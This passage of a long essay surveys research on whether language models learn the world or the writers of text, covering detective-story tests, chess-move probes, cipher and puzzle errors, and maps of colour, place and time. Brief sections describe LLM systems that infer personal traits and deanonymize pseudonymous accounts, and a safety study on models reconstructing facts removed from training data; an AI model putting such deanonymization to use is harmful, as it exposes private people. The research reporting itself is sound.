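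GPT-5 was already ahead of the average person after the introduction, when there was hardly any evidence to reason about. Its lead at this stage was larger on questions that depend more on induction, meaning generalisation from earlier cases, although a version of GPT-5 had rated which questions these were. One explanation is that GPT-5 had learned how such cases usually go. That knowledge might be about real crimes or about crime stories, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did worse relative to people as cases got longer.

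Zou and Xu's stories are harder in a different way, because the model has to decide which sentences are clues. In the second story, it must choose up to 20 of 134 sentences and say which of nine characters took part in a murder. One participant in the murder limps after a fight, with an apparently injured left leg and a crutch under his left arm. The injury is fake. People normally hold a crutch on the side opposite the injury, but Zou and Xu never point this out in the story.

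The runs came from eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nine characters allow more than 500 possible combinations, so chance doesn't explain why 31 of the 37 usable runs settled on the same wrong one. Zou and Xu say that there is plenty of surface evidence against this group of characters. At one point in the story, an incriminating sentence appears next to one that helps to clear somebody. The models chose the incriminating sentence 25 times and never chose the other. In this, they resembled the gullible reader more than the brilliant or the experienced one.

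Zou and Xu acknowledge that two stories can't support general conclusions. They haven't yet processed the records of the thousands of people who played the stories as online games. They tested the models on the second story at least nine days after its release, so they can't rule out that a model had seen it. They also told the models to trust the narrator, an instruction that would have made *Roger Ackroyd* impossible to solve.

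### Changing a clue and keeping the style

An author could separate the two routes by writing two versions of a mystery with the same characters, style, length and order of events, changing only a few details of the evidence so that a different person is guilty. A reader who follows the clues would change their answer between versions, while a reader who relies on genre would name the same suspect in both.

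The loss makes this precise. Suppose that Anna is guilty in one version and Boris in the other, and that a predictor ignores the altered details. It gives Anna a probability *p* and Boris a probability *q* in both versions, so its average loss on the name is

−½ × log₂(*p* × *q*)

Since *p* and *q* add up to at most 1, their product is at most ¼, and the average loss is at least 1 bit. Experience with detective fiction cannot lower this bound. An average below 1 bit would therefore show that the model had used the altered details. A predictor that follows the evidence and gives the guilty person a probability of 0.8 each time has an average loss of 0.32 bits.

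The model might still have used the clues superficially. Authors rarely mention a crutch for no reason, so a model could learn to suspect any character described with an odd detail. One could test this with Zou and Xu's limping man by keeping the crutch under his left arm but mentioning early on that he had lost the use of his right arm. The crutch would be just as conspicuous, but it would no longer be evidence that he was faking. The model should become less suspicious of him if it understands how people use crutches, but not if it only reacts to odd details.

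The cleanest test of Sutskever's claim would use a base model and stories written after its training ended, and would measure the probability of the culprit's name directly after "that person's name is". The model couldn't write out a long analysis before answering, as reasoning models do. Measuring the loss on the detective's explanation as well would show whether the model had also predicted the method.

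Zou and Xu have planned two experiments but haven't run them yet. In the first, a version of the altered-evidence test, they will change key evidence while keeping the story coherent and see whether the models' answers change. In the second, they will mark the key sentences for the models and see whether that changes whom they accuse.

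## What trained models encode about writers and about facts

The detective tests judged models by the names they gave, but a model can get the right name from the plot or from the conventions of the genre. Researchers can find out more about what a network has learned by reading its internal activations, or by asking questions for which the facts and writers' habits lead to different answers.

If the world-model position is right, the activations should contain the state of whatever the text describes, and the network should use it. If the writer-model position is right, the activations should contain traits of the writer, and changing the supposed writer should change the output even when the facts stay the same. The output should also lean towards what people usually write, even on questions with a single correct answer. A network could show all of these results, and the grounding objection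 is compatible with any of them.

### Chess games as text

A written record of a chess game lists the moves, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", but not the board positions or the players' skill, which affects the moves they choose. The position is a hidden variable about the game, and skill is a hidden variable about the people who produced the record. Researchers can check both, because the moves and the rules determine the position, and chess sites publish players' Elo ratings, which rise with skill.

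Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in 16 million chess games that people had played online. The network started with no information about the rules, but 99.8% of the moves it made were legal. In a sample of 100 games it played, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so it wasn't reciting old games.

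Karvonen then trained one probe for each square to identify whether it was empty or which of the twelve kinds of piece stood on it. On new games, the probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, or about one mistake every four boards. The same probes on a network with random parameters classified 74.7% correctly, or about sixteen mistakes per board. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network.

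A good predictor of chess moves needs both the board position and the player's skill. Suppose White can win a queen with a move that is hard to spot. Strong players find it 80% of the time and weak players 20%, and the two groups are equally common. A predictor without the position can't tell that the move exists. One with the position but not the player's skill can do no better than give the move a probability of 1/2, for a log loss of 1 bit on whether White plays it. With both, the average loss falls to 0.72 bits.

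Karvonen edited the network's activations to test whether it used the information the probes had found. He picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the pattern that the probe associated with that piece on that square, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. If the network used this information, it should then play as if the piece had vanished. After the edit, 92% of its moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were, because the network usually moved that piece.

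For skill, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference to adjust the network's skill. The network normally won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. Turning skill down reduced this to 11.9%, while turning it up raised it only to 72.3%. Turning skill up helped much more when every game began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

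The random moves probably looked like the work of bad players, so the network predicted more bad moves. A probe classed 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Unfamiliar positions may also have hurt the network, but the dial recovered about half of the lost performance without adding information about any position, so the network could play better than it did. It was probably predicting a weak player, much as the model in Andreas's example answered less truthfully when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

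The probes found the true board position, and the edits show that the network relied on it. On the writer-model view, however, what matters is how the player sees the game, and a player who overlooks a bishop acts on a false picture of the board. The network apparently predicts blunders from the true position and an estimate of how often players of that strength make mistakes. It might also represent what a player has overlooked, but nobody can train a probe to look for that because there are no labels for it.

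Chess, however, can't distinguish between the two views, because doing so requires a case where writers contradict the facts. The recorded moves completely determine the position, and a player can't put a false move in the record the way a witness can misreport an accident.

### What probes can't show

The probes alone wouldn't have justified most of these conclusions. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input, so a probe can extract some information from them. The random network's 69.3% accuracy on skill is therefore a better baseline than 50% chance for judging the trained network's 90.5%.

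A probe also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information it reads. In Karvonen's smaller network, with 25 million parameters, the success of deleting a piece depended heavily on which layer he edited. After edits at the best single layer, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5% after edits at the last layer and 41% with no edit. Even if a probe could still read the board at the last layer, changing the board there would barely affect the move.

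Edits can also change a network's output by damaging it. Deleting one pawn blurred the other pawns in the network's internal board, and pushing the skill edit too far produced illegal moves and random characters. Damage is an unlikely explanation for the 92%, since it wouldn't make a network choose moves that are legal on a board it has never been shown.

A failed probe also does not prove that the information is missing. In the earlier work on Othello, Kenneth Li and colleagues could read the board only with relatively complex probes. Neel Nanda and colleagues later succeeded with simple ones by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, because the network records each disc from the point of view of the player to move. The same cautions apply to the probes for place and time, and for truth and falsehood, described in later sections.

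### Strangers and famous authors

Much of the evidence about writers of ordinary prose comes from asking a finished assistant to guess their personal attributes. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) used 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, each labelled by hand for up to eight attributes, including age, sex, occupation, income and location. Nine language models guessed these attributes from the comments. The best results were 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses.

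Staab and colleagues give the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, because the manoeuvre is typical of that city. The commuter never mentions Melbourne, so the guess needs both a fact about the world and an idea of who might write such a sentence. Models could still infer many attributes after the researchers ran the comments through tools that remove personal information, because slang and context remained.

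The headline figure slightly overstates the models' ability. The annotators graded the 1,184 labels by difficulty and put 872 in the two easiest of five grades. More than a quarter of the labels were for sex, which is easy to guess correctly by chance. The labels are also the annotators' own inferences, though the annotators, unlike the models, could see which forums the comments came from and search the web for the harder cases. However, Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

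The task is still not trivial for later models. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) gave models 50 tweets per user and asked them to infer the user's occupation and interests. Gemini did best. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did about equally well on broad occupational groups and worse on narrower ones.

A model that recognises a famous novelist can draw on everything it has read by and about that person, but it has to work out a stranger's traits, such as being a nurse, from the page. In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) partly separate these two abilities. They took 81 novels by 27 authors, fine-tuned models to name the author of a single sentence of 20 to 50 words, and held back one novel by each author. The two largest models got over 50% right overall, where chance would give 3.7%. On the held-back novels, their accuracy was about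 6.5 times chance, or roughly 24%.

So the models had learned something about each author's style that carried over to another book, but much of their skill was specific to books they had seen. The held-back novels date from before 1938 and were probably in the pretraining data anyway. Hicke and Mimno conclude that Llama-3 relied on what it had memorized in pretraining, while Flan-T5 picked up the styles during the additional training.

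*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) combines the two abilities. Its system links pseudonymous accounts to real people, or to each other, by summarising posts, searching for candidates and ranking them, and it outperforms older methods. Each small detail a user posts makes a match more likely. But the system finds people by searching, so its success is weak evidence of how many individuals a network has stored information about.

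All of these experiments either prompt the model explicitly to infer the writer's traits or train it to do so. Like probes, they show that a network can extract the traits. They don't show that it estimates a writer's age whenever it continues a text, although doing so would lower its loss.

### Careless programmers

Code lets researchers look for a writer's traits in the continuation itself. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models program beginnings that contained a potential bug, meaning code that runs but may lead to a wrong result. The remaining lines could often work around the bug to produce a correct program, but the models mostly failed to write such lines.

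*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) used real code from projects with a history of bugs. When GPT-3.5 completed the code for one graphics routine, it reproduced a mistake that the programmers had long since fixed.

A model that predicts writers ought to write worse code after a flawed opening, because a program that begins badly was probably written by someone careless, who will make more mistakes. But there are more mundane explanations. The model may not notice the bug, or it may find a flawed program harder to finish. It may also have memorised the faulty version, as *LLMs are Bug Replicators* suggests. A better test would put the mistake in a finished part of the file that has no bearing on the missing lines, and check whether the new code still got worse. The random openings in chess come closer to this test, because the skill dial could undo part of the effect.

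### Likely words and correct answers

In the chess experiments, the supposed player determined how well the network played. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the habits of writers also affect tasks in which only a rule should matter. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) The paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a short procedure can solve. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on internet forums often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, known as rot-13.

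The researchers prepared three sets of 100 sentences. The most probable set came from a news site. They made the middle set by replacing some words with improbable ones that kept the grammar intact, and the least probable set by shuffling the words of the middle set. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a message depended strongly on what the message said, even though the decoding procedure is the same for every message.

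| Task | GPT-4, likely answer | GPT-4, unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Turn Pig Latin back into English | 83% | 28% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Move each "a", "an" or "the" back one place | 83% | 2% |

The errors tended towards ordinary prose. When a message ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 decoded it as "a bridge of their own". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which says that the best output is the one that maximises

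P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is how likely the decoded sentence is as a piece of text, and P(input | output) is how well the cipher text fits that sentence. If a model applied the cipher perfectly, only one output would fit, so P(output) would make no difference.

Suppose that "own" is a thousand times likelier than "owl" at that point. In rot-13, "owl" ends in "y" and "own" ends in "a". If the model decodes each letter correctly 99% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 25 letters, a "y" is about 2,500 times likelier to come from "l" than from "n", which is enough to make "owl" the more probable answer. If it decodes letters correctly only 90% of the time, the ratio drops to 225, and "own" is more probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's errors look as they would if it did this calculation, not that it does.

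By this reasoning, the preference for likely text isn't foolish, since a person reading a smudged telegram would also choose "own". The error shows how loosely GPT-4 had learned the cipher, and the results for different shifts show this more directly. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, the one Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Its accuracy was below 3% for every shift except 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text. A model that had learned the general rule would also have decoded a shift of 2. With one rare shift, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous line unrelated to the message, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

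Sorting is a useful control. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. Ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending.

Similarly, GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often in web text and for 23% of those mentioned least often, although Wikipedia lists them all. So the network does hold facts about the subject matter, but it holds them less reliably when people write about them less often.

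GPT-4 had learned part of the layout of a keyboard from text. McCoy and colleagues asked it to replace each letter of a sentence with its right-hand neighbour on a keyboard. It got no sentence entirely right, but it typically made 18 errors per sentence, whereas a model using only the letters shown in the prompt would have made 37. Its errors fell to 8 when the prompt included the three rows of letters, and to 4 when the prompt listed every replacement.

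These results come from a 2023 model that mostly answered without working through the steps, and McCoy and colleagues say that better prompting raises the scores. They claim that unlikely answers are harder for such models, not impossible.

### What remains in newer models

The effect also appears in a reasoning model, though developers train such models to get answers right and not only to predict text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tasks with a preview version of OpenAI's o1. On rot-13, its accuracy was 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. Both figures were far above GPT-4's, but the drop between them was similar.

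The gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed for o1, but it reappeared on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i". It also showed in the length of o1's hidden reasoning. o1 scored 99.9% on acronyms made from the second letters of words, a rare task, and 100% on ordinary acronyms, but it used far more tokens on the rare task. Training on correct answers had evidently taught o1 procedures that GPT-4 lacked, though its original training in prediction still made some of them take more reasoning than others.

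At least for older models, part of the gap came from how the question was asked. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts with an explicit strategy helped most on the rarer shifts, possibly because they told the model what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet.

A related problem is that newer models can answer a familiar question in place of the one asked. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed well-known puzzles to make the answers trivial, as a river-crossing puzzle would be if the boat had room for everyone. Models often answered the original puzzle instead, and this was also the most common error for the reasoning models o3 and R1. They did better when the same easy problem appeared in a different setting, so the errors came from the resemblance to the original puzzle rather than the reasoning required.

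*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) similarly altered the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show host opens a losing door, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining one. Switching is wrong in the altered version, but several models still recommended it. Models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did worst across the paper's altered puzzles.

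*ReverseMath* (2026) reverses mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity. On one reversed problem, a model correctly calculated −1, then argued that a number of feet can't be negative and changed its answer to 20, the solution to the original problem. Models reverted to the original answer less often on newer sets of problems, as we would expect if they were remembering solutions that had been online for years.

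Memory of a particular text can't explain everything, however. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine recent models straightforward questions written in the style of riddles. The questions contained no trick and were probably not in the training data. The models gave an inventive answer in 49.7% of trials, compared with 82.7% for genuine riddles. The lower rate suggests that the content of the questions affected the answers, but the models still often gave the kind of answer that usually follows a riddle.

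## Colour, place and time recovered from text alone

GPT-4 learned part of the physical layout of a keyboard from text. Colours, places and dates have an arrangement too. Orange lies between red and yellow, Belgium between France and the Netherlands, and 1850 between 1800 and 1900. Researchers can study how much of this structure text contains, regardless of how a model uses it.

In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever told Huang that networks trained only on text learn that red is more similar to orange than to blue, and that blue is more similar to purple than to yellow. He estimated that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, and so badly needs other sources of information. A network can train on trillions, so he spoke of an exchange rate between text and sight, though he gave no figure for it and accepted that images also teach things that text doesn't capture.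 Most of the experiments below test whether the structure is present in text, and few measure how many words it takes to learn it.

### Colour words and colour space

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how different colours look to people with the distances between language models' embeddings of the colour words. The human data came from an earlier study in which 51 Americans named each of 330 colour samples. Every sample has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance matches how different two colours look, so averaging the positions of the samples that people called "orange" gives the word a position in that space. The main models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which learned by filling in hidden words or spotting replaced ones rather than by predicting the next token.

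Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common colour words, which form 153 pairs, and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the two spaces agreed in ranking the pairs by similarity. The spaces agree on a comparison, such as red–orange against red–blue, when both rank the same pair as more similar. τ is the share of comparisons on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

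BERT's best layer reached a τ of 0.24 when the colour words appeared in uniform sentences such as "the skirt is red". This means it agreed with human vision on about 62% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. The match is real but weak, and much cruder than Sutskever's examples suggest.

A simpler method, fastText, did nearly as well. It gives each word a single fixed embedding and reached a τ of 0.23, while raw counts of neighbouring words reached only 0.11 to 0.17. Abdou and colleagues say that large models encode colour space markedly better than simple ones, but the gap is large only for the raw counts. Size did help within the BERT family, where the smallest model's τ was only 0.08. The study compares networks of different sizes but does not measure the effect of the amount of text.

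In a second test, a linear map from the embeddings to CIELAB explained far more of the variation for every model, including the raw counts. This test is easier than it looks because the inputs already contained information from people who could see the colours. The researchers represented each colour sample by averaging the embeddings of the names that the 51 people had given it, so a sample that half of them called "blue" and half "green" was already halfway between the two.

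The way people use a colour word affected how well its embedding matched colour space. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, probably because those phrases give little information about how anything looks. Words that more often modified a noun, and modified a wider variety of nouns, matched better. Plain statements like "the banana is yellow" gave no detectable advantage, although they are the closest thing in ordinary prose to the assertions in Merrill and colleagues' proof.

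Later models do better when researchers ask them directly. Marjieh and colleagues had language models rate how similar two colours, or two pitches, are. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), which summarises the work, the ratings covered six sensory domains and yielded a recognisable colour wheel and a helix for pitch, on which notes an octave apart sit above one another. But books describe the colour wheel in words, so a model could produce these ratings by recalling those descriptions.

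*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines the activations instead. In several families of models, the match with CIELAB peaked in the middle layers and faded towards the output, where the network has to produce a word. According to the paper, similarity between colours helps with intermediate processing, but the loss doesn't reward keeping it to the end. Descriptions such as "bright red", which contain one of the few basic colour terms that everybody uses, matched three to four times better at the peak than descriptions like "dull teal".

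### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and can reason about what causes an object's colour. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf or Blind* describes work in which blind and sighted adults gave almost the same similarity judgments for visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse".

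Language seems to pass on associations that nobody teaches. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age do too, but less strongly. People must therefore be able to acquire some of the association without experiencing colour, though seeing probably strengthens it.

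Blind people's knowledge is less complete for fine detail. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study described there, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. In the similarity judgments reported in *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people differed more over pairs of birds or mammals, such as a crow and a dove, than over pairs of places, such as a swamp and a bay. Sighted people can see how a crow and a dove differ, so they don't need to describe the difference to each other.

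These findings support Sutskever's claim that language carries a good deal of visual structure, and suggest that it carries the broad outline more easily than the detail. They don't answer the grounding objection, because blind people have touch, hearing and other people to ask. "Heavier" means something to them because they have lifted things. Blind people also learn the order of the colours from something like a billion words, so not every learner learns from text at the same rate as a network.

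### How counts of words inherit distances

People write about similar or neighbouring things in the same passages, or with the same surrounding words, so counts of which words occur together depend on the distances between those things, even when no one states the distances. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how such counts produce circles, curves and maps.

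They start with a table of word pairs. For each pair, they count how often the two words occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, and divide that by how often this would happen by chance, given how common each word is. The logarithm of this ratio, called the pair's pointwise mutual information, is its entry in the table. If "ski" and "December" occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their entry is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. An entry of zero means the words occur together no more or less often than chance would predict.

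Simple word-embedding programs such as word2vec give each word a list of numbers. They choose the numbers so that multiplying two words' lists position by position and adding up the results gives roughly the table's entry for that pair. The lists have far fewer numbers than the table has columns, so the programs keep only the strongest patterns in the table.

For the months, the entries depend almost entirely on the interval between them. January and February occur together about as often as November and December do. Now put the months on a clock face, 30 degrees apart, and give each month at angle θ the two numbers cos θ and sin θ. For two months *i* and *j*, the multiplication gives

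cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

which depends only on the interval between them. Neighbouring months score 0.87, months three apart score 0, and months half a year apart score −1. A circle is therefore a very economical way to store a table of this kind. The real entries don't follow a cosine exactly, so the embeddings also contain smaller waves that go round two or more times a year.

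Years don't wrap around, so the same mathematics gives them an open curve with ripples in it. Karkada and colleagues found this curve in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, with kinks at the two world wars, which have an unusual number of articles. For the 48 contiguous US states, they assumed only that two states' names appear together less often the further apart the states are. This assumption predicted the main patterns in the embeddings, which vary slowly across the map. The circle of months and the curve of years also appear inside Gemma 2, a language model from Google.

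*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other shapes. How often two celestial objects are mentioned together depends roughly on the angle between them in the sky, which puts their embeddings on a sphere. Transposing or inverting Bach's chorales barely changes the statistics of their chords, and the geometry of the chord embeddings follows from this symmetry.

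To test whether the circle reflects only the habit of reciting the months in order, rather than the seasons, Karkada and colleagues reset every entry between two months to its chance value. The embeddings still formed a circle in the right order, because the months also differ in how often they occur with other words. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

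Even a crude summary of the word counts recovers a hidden variable, the time of year. This is good evidence for the half of Sutskever's claim that concerns text, since the seasons have left a projection there, but weak evidence about understanding, because the program that recovered them only compressed a table of word counts.

### Maps and timelines

Text reflects how places relate to each other, as it does for months. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities with latent semantic analysis, an older method that also uses counts of which words occur together. Later researchers predicted geographic coordinates from word2vec embeddings.

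Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for the same information in Llama-2 base models with up to 70 billion parameters. They collected almost 40,000 names of places around the world, along with lists of places in the United States and New York City, historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They ran each entry through the network, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained a linear probe on some of the entries to predict latitude and longitude, or a date.

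On names the probe hadn't seen, the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for places in the world and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died. (An R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) The New York City list scored lowest, at 0.36, presumably because most of the schools, churches and bus stations on it are obscure. Larger models did better on every list, and more complex probes hardly improved the results. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made little difference, so the network seems to retrieve a place's location even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

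Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a probe trained on coordinates could produce what looks like a map even if the network records only which country a place is in. The probe could learn where each country is and put every place at its country's centre. To test for this, they trained probes with one country at a time left out. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, which would be 0.5 for random guesses. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16 for the largest model. The probes typically put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence that the network represents space itself.

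*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested simple word embeddings on the same places and historical figures. These embeddings represent a name by averaging the fixed vectors of its words, without reading them as a sequence, so the average for "Canary Islands" includes information about birds. The paper also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed embedding and so keeps things that share a name separate. The table compares the methods on the items for which all of them have an embedding.

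| | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| One fixed embedding per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

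Predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A model could therefore reach an R² of 0.9 on this list with imperfect knowledge of countries and no knowledge of where places lie within them. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude on the full set of test places. No method put historical figures from the same century in a meaningful order.

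Barenholtz also looked for words that indicate where a place is. The embeddings of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of places further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". These words reflect who writes about a place and in what variety of English, rather than describing its location. A probe can therefore predict longitude partly from writers' habits. This is consistent with the writer-model position, though those habits depend on where people live.

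When he left out an entire continent, every method did worse than putting all the places at their average position. This is a harsh test, because Karkada and colleagues show that a probe can build a straight coordinate by combining the waves in the embeddings, and there is no reason to expect a combination fitted to one part of the world to be accurate elsewhere. Longitude is also awkward for a linear probe, since Fiji and Samoa are neighbours but have longitudes near +180 and −180. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found a correlation of 0.93 after treating longitude as a circle, which suggests that the probes failed partly because of how longitude was represented.

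Language models still outperform the simple methods. Llama-2's median error was less than a third of that of the fixed article embeddings. It also had to work out which place each name meant, whereas someone had already done this for the embeddings. But the gain was mostly in picking the right country or century, and Barenholtz argues that richer word associations could produce that too. He tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters, and he sets aside experiments that intervene on a network, such as Gurnee and Tegmark's on individual neurons that track place and time.

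His result supports Li and colleagues' warning that a map found inside a network may already be present in counts of words. To show that the network uses the map, researchers have to give it a task that requires a map.

### Combining facts across documents

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) addresses a concern in AI safety that developers might remove a dangerous fact from the training text but leave hints of it scattered across other documents. Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 further training on short exchanges about places with invented names, such as "City 50337". Each exchange gave only the distance or direction between one of these places and a known city, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but this was not stated in any document.

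The hidden city's distance from Sydney puts it on a circle around Sydney, its distance from a second city usually leaves two candidates, and a third distance decides between them, so no single document is enough to locate it. Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. They added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised, and used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. The trained models predicted distances to other distant cities with an average error of 283 km, but did worse on nearby ones.

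The researchers then asked kinds of questions that had not appeared in this training, such as which country City 50337 is in and what people commonly eat there. Without writing out any reasoning, the models gave the correct answers more often than they gave those same answers about the other hidden cities, which was the baseline. In other experiments, models trained on single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unknown function could sometimes define it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with work in which models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that behaviour when asked.

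The city experiment comes closer than any probe to showing that a model uses geography, because the model had to get from the distances to France and French food itself. But all five hidden places were famous cities. GPT-3.5 probably already associated Paris with roughly the right distances to Sydney and Tokyo, so the training may have just linked the new name to what the model had already learned about Paris. A hidden point in the middle of the Pacific would be a better test. The model would have no familiar place to link the name to, and estimating the point's distance from a city not used in training would require something closer to a map.

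Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, though GPT-4 was better at it than GPT-3.5. They also put up to 200 of the training examples directly into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions. The model essentially failed the city task this way, even though it could name the city after training on thousands of distances. The researchers did not let it write out its reasoning, and GPT-4 did better in early trials.

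## What text leaves out or distorts

GPT-3.5 could work out that City 50337 was Paris because its training documents contained the distances. Many other facts never get written down, which fits Sutskever's metaphor, since a projection always loses something. Text loses information in three ways. Some facts are so obvious that people rarely bother to state them, such as the colour of an ordinary banana. Others are hard to put into words, such as how firmly to hold a ripe banana without squashing it. And sometimes one text fits several different worlds equally well, so even a perfect reader couldn't tell which one it came from.

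### What people don't bother to write

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme describe reporting bias, the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, while "was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". They also ran a program that extracts general claims from sentences. It extracted almost a million claims that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen.

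Accidents show the same thing. In 2006, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. (The text covers more than one country and one year, so the comparison is rough.)

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why text leaves out or distorts parts of the world. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to say as much as the listener needs and no more. We mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two, and we don't write that we paid for a book and then owned it. The second is that people write about what interests them, however rare it is. A program that takes text at face value can therefore draw false conclusions. Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because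 all the people from that time in its database were.

### Correcting for the writers' habits

Suppose that 95% of the bananas people see are yellow and 5% are green. Writers mention the colour of a yellow banana 1% of the time and of a green one 20% of the time, because a green banana is more worth remarking on. For every 10,000 bananas that turn up in their writing, we get:

| | Yellow | Green |
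|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 9,500 | 500 |
| Chance that the writer mentions the colour | 1% | 20% |
| Mentions of the colour | 95 | 100 |

Of the 195 mentions, 51% are of green bananas, so the raw counts would suggest that most bananas are green. A reader who knows how likely writers are to mention each color can correct for this by dividing each count by the chance of a mention. That gives 95 ÷ 0.01 = 9,500 yellow bananas and 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500 green ones, which recovers the true share of 95% yellow.

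This calculation depends only on the ratio between the two chances, and a rough value for that ratio gives a close estimate. A reader who thought that writers were 10 times as likely to mention green, when the true figure is 20, would still estimate that 90% of bananas are yellow. The reader can also infer a banana's colour when the text leaves it out. Of the 9,805 bananas whose colour nobody mentions, 96% are yellow, so if a story says only that someone ate a banana, it is safe to picture a yellow one.

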